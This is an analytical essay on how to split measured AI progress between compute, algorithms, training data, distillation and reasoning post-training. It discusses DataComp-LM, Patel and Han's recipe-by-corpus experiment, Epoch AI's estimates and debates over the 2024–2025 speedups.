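- Optimizations for particular hardware. These could make training 20 times as fast as a careless first version, but perhaps only 3 times as fast as a version from many months later.
- Better training data, including text from larger models.
- New abilities that don't fit a measure of efficiency, such as working with images.

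Byrnes's estimate for the core algorithm relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. One commenter objected that they had tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40, including Muon and newer forms of attention. Gundlach replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023, the same period as the estimate they were trying to explain. That answers the objection to the study, but Byrnes applies its results to 2026, so he has to guess at the gains made after mid-2023.

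The same commenter disputed the 20× figure for hardware optimization, which an earlier version of the post had presented less carefully. Large training runs have used a fairly steady share of their chips' peak speed: 30 percent for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 percent for PaLM in 2022 and 39 percent for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure the commenter gives is 55 percent, less than twice the lowest.

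Byrnes accepted the figures and rewrote the section to separate two comparisons. Engineers may make training many times faster on a fixed set of chips. But developers keep moving to faster chips and larger clusters, which are harder to use fully, so much of this work only prevents utilization from falling. Because utilization can't exceed 100 percent, raising it can produce a 20-fold speedup only if it starts at 5 percent or less, so any gain that large would also need other changes, such as arithmetic with fewer bits.

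This affects attribution because hardware-based estimates of training compute already include utilization. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. Training becomes 1.5 times as fast because the chips perform 1.5 times as many operations in the same time, and the compute estimate already includes those operations. Adding a 1.5× algorithmic gain would count the same improvement twice.

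Byrnes checked his list against nanochat, Karpathy's later training project, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, roughly 600× less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that the reduction could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimization and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and didn't measure them separately, so other combinations would fit just as well.

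## Experiments that vary the training data

The 8× for better data in that breakdown is based on little measurement. Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed and took the figure from earlier papers. To measure what better text contributes, researchers have to change the text and keep the training method the same.

### The argument that most of the progress is data

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters are wrong to divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", because a large part of the second category is really better data. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter calls his the best case they know of for this view.

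Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He credits Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people use to test models. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models and the amount spent on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it (as far as he could tell) from large AI developers. The two companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

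He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. A child who has been drilled for an exam will outscore an equally able child who has never seen one. Llama 2 may well answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests for that.

These examples don't isolate the effect of data. Qwen3 was trained on more text, which takes more compute for a model of a given size, and its post-training was different too. High spending on data shows that developers expect it to improve their models, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge admits that he is writing from experience without detailed evidence, and that his case is "theoretically just vibes". He proposes testing it by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute.

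When a reader shared his argument on LessWrong, commenters discussed the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction and the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain. The gap was about threefold in an early version of the study, and one commenter noted that a naive reading would limit the contribution of data to that factor over 11 years. A co-author replied that the team had never claimed data must fill the gap. The team measures gains using loss, and better data may improve exam scores much more than it lowers loss on a fixed text. The gap, which has since grown to 6.5-fold, is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the contribution of data.

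### One recipe, many training sets

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest in which only the data varies. It supplies 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the main track, participants choose which documents to keep, then train a model with a fixed recipe. The contest has five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens. The largest scale takes about 550 times as much compute as the smallest.

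Loss isn't a fair way to rank models trained on different text, so the contest uses 53 tests. Its main score, CORE, averages the scores on 22 of them and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments, and some of the largest gains came from routine steps. A better tool for extracting text from web pages raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 20.7 to 24.1. The best quality filter was a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and its results depended heavily on the examples of good text it learned from. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the classifier learned from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it learned from a mix of instructions, answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

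In the best-known comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on the new dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, against 66.2 percent for Llama 3 8B, and did nearly as well on the average of all 53 tests. Llama 3 8B took 6.6 times as much compute to train, but part of that difference reflects Meta's preference for a small model rather than the quality of the data. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for a model of that size. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger model could have reached the same loss with about half the compute.

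Li and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on two different datasets, which is a fairer test:

| Training set | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

DCLM-Baseline beats FineWeb-Edu on both scores with half the tokens, and so half the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain over FineWeb-Edu is therefore more than 2×, even though FineWeb-Edu is also carefully filtered.

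Other dataset changes have produced gains of a similar size. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) estimates that training on FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, takes 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to match GPT-3's scores as training on FineWeb-Edu. In March 2026, the contributors to Karpathy's nanochat switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, and the time needed to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of about 1.4.

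The contest also shows that small experiments are a good guide to which dataset is better. Across ten datasets, scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.885 with scores at 7 billion parameters. This doesn't mean that a better dataset saves the same amount of compute at both sizes.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public corpus of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in optimizer, normalization, position encoding and activation function. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb draws on far more of the web, and its filter is a classifier trained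 to predict which text will improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations once, with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also measured performance at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using at least three random seeds for each point. At each budget they varied the model's size and chose the size that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the model's own corpus. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, passages of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size.

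They tuned the peak learning rate, which they considered the most important setting. For most recipes, they searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to predict it for other combinations. For OLMo 2, they used the rates its developers had published for small models.

The score is OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a gain, Patel and Han took the score of the older version at a given budget and found the smallest budget with which the newer version could match it. These are the results:

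| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Newer recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× |

The 15× is a calculation from their yearly figure, compounded over six years.

Patel and Han's headline is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. But compute-equivalent gains multiply, so the ratio between them doesn't show how much of the total each one accounts for. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is

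log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) ≈ 65 percent

Better data was worth about 3.6 doublings of compute, and better recipes about 1.9. By this measure, data contributed a little under twice as much as recipes, rather than more than three times as much. These shares are also calculated from Patel and Han's figures, and they do not account for a large discrepancy in the table.

### Why the gains don't multiply

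If the two gains were independent, using the 2025 corpus and recipe together should reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured gain is a third of that. Yet Patel and Han conclude that data and model improvements are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations.

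Both results can be true because the 88 percent is based on scores at a single compute budget, while the gains are measured in compute. Converting between them depends on how quickly each combination's score falls as its budget shrinks.

Suppose a new corpus adds 6 points to the score, a new recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. Suppose also that with either change alone, cutting compute tenfold lowers the score by 5.5 points. The new corpus alone can then match the old score with 10^(6/5.5), or about 12 times, less compute, and the new recipe alone with about 3.5 times less. If the combination also lost 5.5 points for each tenfold cut, it could match the old score with about 43 times less compute. If it lost 7.7 points instead, the reduction would be only 10^(9/7.7), or about 15 times, even though the two gains are additive at the original budget.

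In this invented example, the new combination's score changes faster with compute than that of the old corpus and recipe, so the measured gain depends on the direction of the comparison, as in Davidson's example. If the old corpus and recipe also gained 5.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, they would need about 43 times as much compute to match the new combination's higher score.

The additive fit also leaves 12 percent of the variation unexplained, which corresponds to a typical error about a third as large as the typical spread of scores. That error is large enough for the 2025 corpus and recipe, one of the 49 combinations, to score less than the sum predicts. Patel and Han trained each combination only once for this analysis, so they can't separate a real interaction from noise. Noise in the gains themselves probably explains some of the discrepancy too. One standard deviation around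 the yearly figure gives a range of 11× to 20× for the joint gain.

If the separate gains were both measured from the 2019 baseline, data's share of the total gain depends heavily on the order in which the changes are added. If the new corpus is added first, it accounts for a factor of 12 out of the total 15×, or 92 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If it is added second, it accounts for a factor of about 4, or 52 percent. The average, data's Shapley share, is 72 percent. Data has the larger share in either order, but its lead may be very small or very large.

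*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* offers some support for the idea that gains from algorithms and data are independent. It compares an ordinary transformer with a modified one on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The modified transformer's advantage grows with compute on both, and its scaling exponent is higher by about the same amount (0.0055 and 0.0051). But the two datasets are much more alike than OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb.

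### What the experiment leaves out

A model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 290 million parameters and be trained on 5.8 billion tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute. Some of the most important improvements in methods could hardly show up in a model this small.

The design also excludes the two largest algorithmic gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. GPT-2 is already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs happened before the experiment's baseline. Patel and Han also chose the best division of compute between parameters and tokens for every combination, so the older recipes benefit from Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery. The 3.7× therefore measures later refinements to the transformer. It leaves out better tokenizers and, because the passages are short, most of the benefit of methods for handling long ones.

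Patel and Han still credit model research, mainly for making large amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research has gone into solving these problems. They count mixture-of-experts, better-placed normalization and FlashAttention as part of that research. A small run that doesn't have these problems can't be used to measure the value of solving them.

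The tests of data are incomplete too. Most of the corpora are selections from the same source, Common Crawl, so the 12.0× figure mainly reflects better extraction and filtering. Patel and Han didn't test model-generated text, material from human experts or newly acquired sources. Their joint gain of 1.57× a year is well below the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, and these omissions may explain part of the difference.

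The Pile shows how much the result depends on the test. This corpus, which is newer than OpenWebText, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it scored much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think these sources help little with English multiple-choice questions, and they expect the Pile's larger size to become an advantage in bigger runs. On a test of programming or law, the Pile might have looked like an improvement even at this scale. A smaller anomaly appeared among the recipes, where GPT-NeoX scored below GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP but had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu.

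The 2025 paper *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes models trained on the web documents most similar to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks. On average, training on unfiltered text took 4.7 times as much compute to match their results on those benchmarks, ranging from 1.8 times on WinoGrande to 10.4 times on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On 39 other benchmarks, the models averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for models trained on DCLM-Baseline. Some of the 12.0× may likewise come from text that suits multiple-choice exams.

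Easy benchmarks can also hide the effects of architecture. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent alternatives. Some recurrent models matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks but couldn't reliably retrieve a birth year from a passage with only 500 tokens of unrelated text. An average benchmark score would not have reflected the transformers' advantage on this task.

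### Does data quality matter less at larger scale?

Patel and Han suspect that better data helps small models most. A small model has little capacity, so learning from poor text leaves less room for useful text, while a large model may be able to learn from both. If so, data would account for a smaller share of the gain in frontier models.

Larger experiments only partly support this. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which took nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Models trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus scored 3 points higher on a ten-benchmark average than those trained on DCLM-Baseline, and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Allen-Zhu's main change to the transformer, which lets each token draw directly on the three before it, added 0.8 points to a different average at the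 same scale and saved about 30 percent of the training tokens.

That comparison sets one architectural change against a whole new corpus, so it can't establish how architecture and data compare in general. Tuning also matters. Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's with the same data and budget, a gap almost as large as the one between Nemotron-CC and DCLM-Baseline. Still, the choice of corpus clearly has a large effect, even in models well above the smallest sizes.

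What does change with scale is how strict the filter should be. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep, in percent, is about

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. The formula gives 4 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 22 percent at 10²³. It would reach 100 percent, meaning no filtering at all, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is far beyond the experiments, and the study warns that the relationship may change as the share approaches 100 percent.

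In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which data is best if compute is unlimited. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five versions. Filtering leaves less text, so a model with a lot of compute has to repeat it, whereas even poor pages contain something new. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the larger models too.

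For the full 240 trillion tokens, however, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less. The prediction is much higher than 4 × 10²⁵ partly because Nemotron-CC had already been cleaned once, while Mohri and colleagues start from nearly raw web text. Both results suggest that filters should loosen as compute grows, but neither is a reason for developers to train on everything today. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly concludes that quality filters are useful mainly for removing bad text at scale, because a tiny selection of the best text lacks diversity.

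Weaker gains from filtering wouldn't necessarily reduce data's share of progress since 2019, because the size of the corpus matters more in larger runs. Patel and Han's largest runs were probably small enough to use OpenWebText without much repetition. A model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would have to go through it about 33 times, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition fades after about four passes. The measured gain from newer data over OpenWebText could therefore grow with scale, even as the advantage of strict filtering shrinks.

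### Text and targets from other models

Some of Nemotron-CC's advantage comes from the compute used to generate its synthetic text, and users of the dataset don't count that compute. A language model wrote about 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens by rephrasing web pages.

Distillation uses another model more directly. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that came next, whereas in distillation a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities show which alternatives were nearly as likely, so the student can learn more from the same passage. Training on text that the teacher generated is a looser form of distillation.

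Training DistilBERT took 3 percent of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, an apparent gain of about 33× in compute efficiency. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103 percent of BERT's compute, and DistilBERT is a slightly worse model than BERT.

Neither figure is right for every purpose. If a developer uses one teacher for k students and divides its training compute equally among them, the gain for each student is

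1 / (0.03 + 1/k)

This is just under 1× for a single student, 7.7× for 10 and 25× for 100. It approaches 33× only when the teacher has so many uses that each student's share of its compute is negligible. (The formula treats DistilBERT as BERT's equal and ignores any compute for running the teacher that the 3 percent leaves out.)

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation is worthwhile, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training up to an amount of compute that increases with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is a better use of the compute. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always does at least as well. A better teacher doesn't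 always help, because a much stronger model can be too hard for a student to imitate.

Generating synthetic text can also take a lot of compute. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters generated the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, that would take 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the compute used to process the original pages or train the generating model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Including the compute for generating the text would nearly double the total for a single model of that size, though the share per model falls as more developers reuse the text.

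Databases of training compute usually list only the compute used to train the final model. If distillation and synthetic text become more common, models will appear to need less compute each year even when the total used to produce them hasn't fallen. An analyst who subtracts only the gains explained by the recorded compute will then count the teacher model's contribution as software progress.

This matters most for models that catch up with existing ones. Epoch AI points out that a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reach its existing level with less compute, but not to reach a higher level with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Even so, Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, one of its leading models in 2025, from GPT-4.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason the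 cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen so quickly.

Hidden teacher compute is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, so he is unsure whether better data can account for such large gains. Developers also pay human experts for some of the better data, and that cost is not counted as compute.

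## Reasoning models and what developers report

The usual records leave out the compute used for teacher models. For reasoning models, they also leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering each question.

Before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, analysts could mostly ignore post-training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models before then used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so pretraining accounted for nearly all of their training compute.

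A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises. Such a model can combine a new training algorithm, new data (the problems and checkers), more post-training compute and more compute per answer. Writing 15 times as many tokens takes about 15 times as many operations. The extra operations raise benchmark scores but don't count as training compute.

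### How much reasoning was worth

Post-training gains predate reasoning models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for techniques like better prompts, access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. Most techniques had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5×, and some more than 20×. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Different techniques helped with different tasks, so the gains can't simply be multiplied together.

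Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same idea to reasoning in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would need to match the score of o1, an early reasoning model. They divided that estimate by the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

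Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other versions of o1 and its successor o3. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. They think the reasoning models took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built on, so the extra training compute can't account for a gain of that size.

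The Claude comparison also allows a rough split of the gain between reasoning training and longer answers, because users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10× would mean about 3.2× from each. Switching extended thinking on multiplies the number of tokens by 10 to 20. But even with it off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training may also come from longer answers.

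This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The estimated gain for o1 is probably too low because, as in the comparison with gpt-oss-20b, the effect of compute in the GPT curve includes some of OpenAI's improvements in method.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its longest thinking budget, gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. Models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

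Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning may have been a larger advance than the transformer, at least on these tests. That is plausible if the transformer was worth around 10×, as Ho's earlier statistical study estimated, but much less so if it was worth the 352× that Gundlach and colleagues later calculated at the compute scale of 2023.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each full generation of GPT than for the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the pattern. OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released less than six months earlier.

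GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at their full 16-bit speed, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The figure of 4 × 10²⁷ in the data from Mertens and colleagues therefore looks much too high.

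Epoch AI explains OpenAI's choice with a hypothetical example. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning methods reduce the pretraining needed by a factor of 10, a developer could reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million.

OpenAI could in principle have built an even better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because reinforcement learning on a large model takes more computation, more experiments and a large supply of good training problems. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, said OpenAI believed GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

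GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, that change by itself would have lowered the score, so other factors must account for more than the entire 12-point gain.

How much compute contributed to GPT-5 depends on whether the total includes all the compute OpenAI used for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of that money paid for the experiments that made GPT-5's post-training work. So compute may have contributed a great deal to GPT-5 by helping researchers find better methods, even though the final training run was smaller.

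GPT-5 is an extreme case of a wider pattern, in which the best models were often not the ones trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would multiply it by more than 50.

### Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves

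Adding post-training compute to the total doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training. Tripling post-training compute raises the total by only 2 percent, from 101 to 103 units. Yet Epoch AI estimates that when reasoning models were new, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. A study that tracks only the total would attribute nearly all of that improvement to software, although part of it came from using more compute where it was most effective.

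That opportunity is temporary, because reinforcement learning that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute needs only two tenfold increases to catch up. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, catching up would take eight months. Tripling reinforcement learning compute again would then double the developer's total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projects that growth in reasoning training will slow to the rate for training compute overall, about 4× a year.

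Researchers also need a different scaling law for this stage. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance rises with reinforcement-learning compute. They fitted S-shaped curves of the form

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

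Khatri and colleagues found that some method choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. The difference matters for attribution because if a new method only halves M, the old method can match it with twice the compute at any scale. If the new method changes B, the size of the gain depends on the amount of compute.

A higher ceiling is harder to express as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose two methods start at 20 percent and share M = 1,000 chip-hours and B = 1, but the old one has a ceiling of 60 percent and the new one 70 percent. After 1,000 chip-hours, the new method scores 45 percent. The old one needs about 1,670 chip-hours to match that, so the gain is 1.7×. After 4,000 chip-hours, the new method scores 60 percent, which the old one can't reach with any finite amount of compute, so the gain becomes infinite.

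### Models with the same loss and different capabilities

Developers have recently published data that help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the losses of OpenAI's base models, which are the models as they stand after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that this measure doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning.

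These are some of the OpenAI figures as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives them. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Longer answers also contributed, and the table can't separate the two effects. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but rising scores of 130, 133 and 140.

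DeepSeek provides another close comparison. Its reasoning model R1 was built on V3 and came out 25 days later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a gain that had been taking non-reasoning models about a year. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without letting them write out their reasoning. The length of task they could complete, measured by how long it takes people, doubled about half as fast as in METR's tests, which allowed written reasoning. METR used software tasks and Redwood Research used a broader set of questions, so written reasoning doesn't account for the entire gap.

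The loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That is probably right about the gains in capability, but pretraining may also have become more efficient. It did if OpenAI trained GPT-4o with less compute than GPT-4 and reached a similar loss. We would need to know the compute used for each model to tell whether this happened.

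OpenAI tested its models on a small collection of text from its own codebase, so the loss may miss improvements on other kinds of text. It also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the figures for this. If it didn't, and the newer tokens are longer, the loss per token would understate the improvement. oaoage reports that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels.

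### Did AI progress speed up once or twice?

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The first reasoning models also brought a one-time jump of 4.7 points, based on the fitted trends for September 12, 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change in April 2024, before any reasoning model was available. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, points out that a break in February or March 2024 would also be too early. Fitting the trend as one continuous line with a bend may explain the early date, because such a line can't jump and has to start rising faster before the jump occurs. Epoch AI's newer trend, extended backward, crosses the older one in about February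 2024. But the LessWrong post also finds several non-reasoning models on the faster trend, which a jump due to reasoning wouldn't explain.

The speedup itself is fairly well supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best overall. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change in pace. The three that showed a speedup mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

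METR gave a different explanation for a second speedup, at Anthropic, attributing most of it to AI systems helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's investigation, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The overall frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models, which were setting the records, began improving faster. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speedup, it could also have caused Anthropic's a year later, and AI research assistance might not be needed to explain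 either.

The public scores agree with the size of Anthropic's change. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, a rise of about 13 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, as Stewart reports, which makes about 24 points a year since then. (Epoch AI changed its scoring method in between, but this moved the scores of recent models by only about a point.)

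The timing is harder to reconcile with nostalgebraist's argument. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had reasoning training, in February 2025, about eight months before METR dates the speedup. The argument works only if Anthropic waited until later that year to scale up this training, and Anthropic hasn't published the compute figures that would show whether it did.

A larger model is another possible explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Anthropic's large Mythos model, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. This requires guessing which of the chart's unnamed models belong to the Mythos family. If the guess is right, part of the apparent doubling came from model size.

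### Reasoning training or AI doing research

One way to test these explanations is to look at a base model's loss, which reinforcement learning can't directly lower because it happens after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Reasoning training can't have directly caused that acceleration, though reasoning models could have contributed by writing or selecting better pretraining text.

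AI research assistance is one possible cause of the fast rate, but a backlog of research is a more ordinary one. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and much more compute within a few months. If so, the fast rate should fade as OpenAI uses up the backlog.

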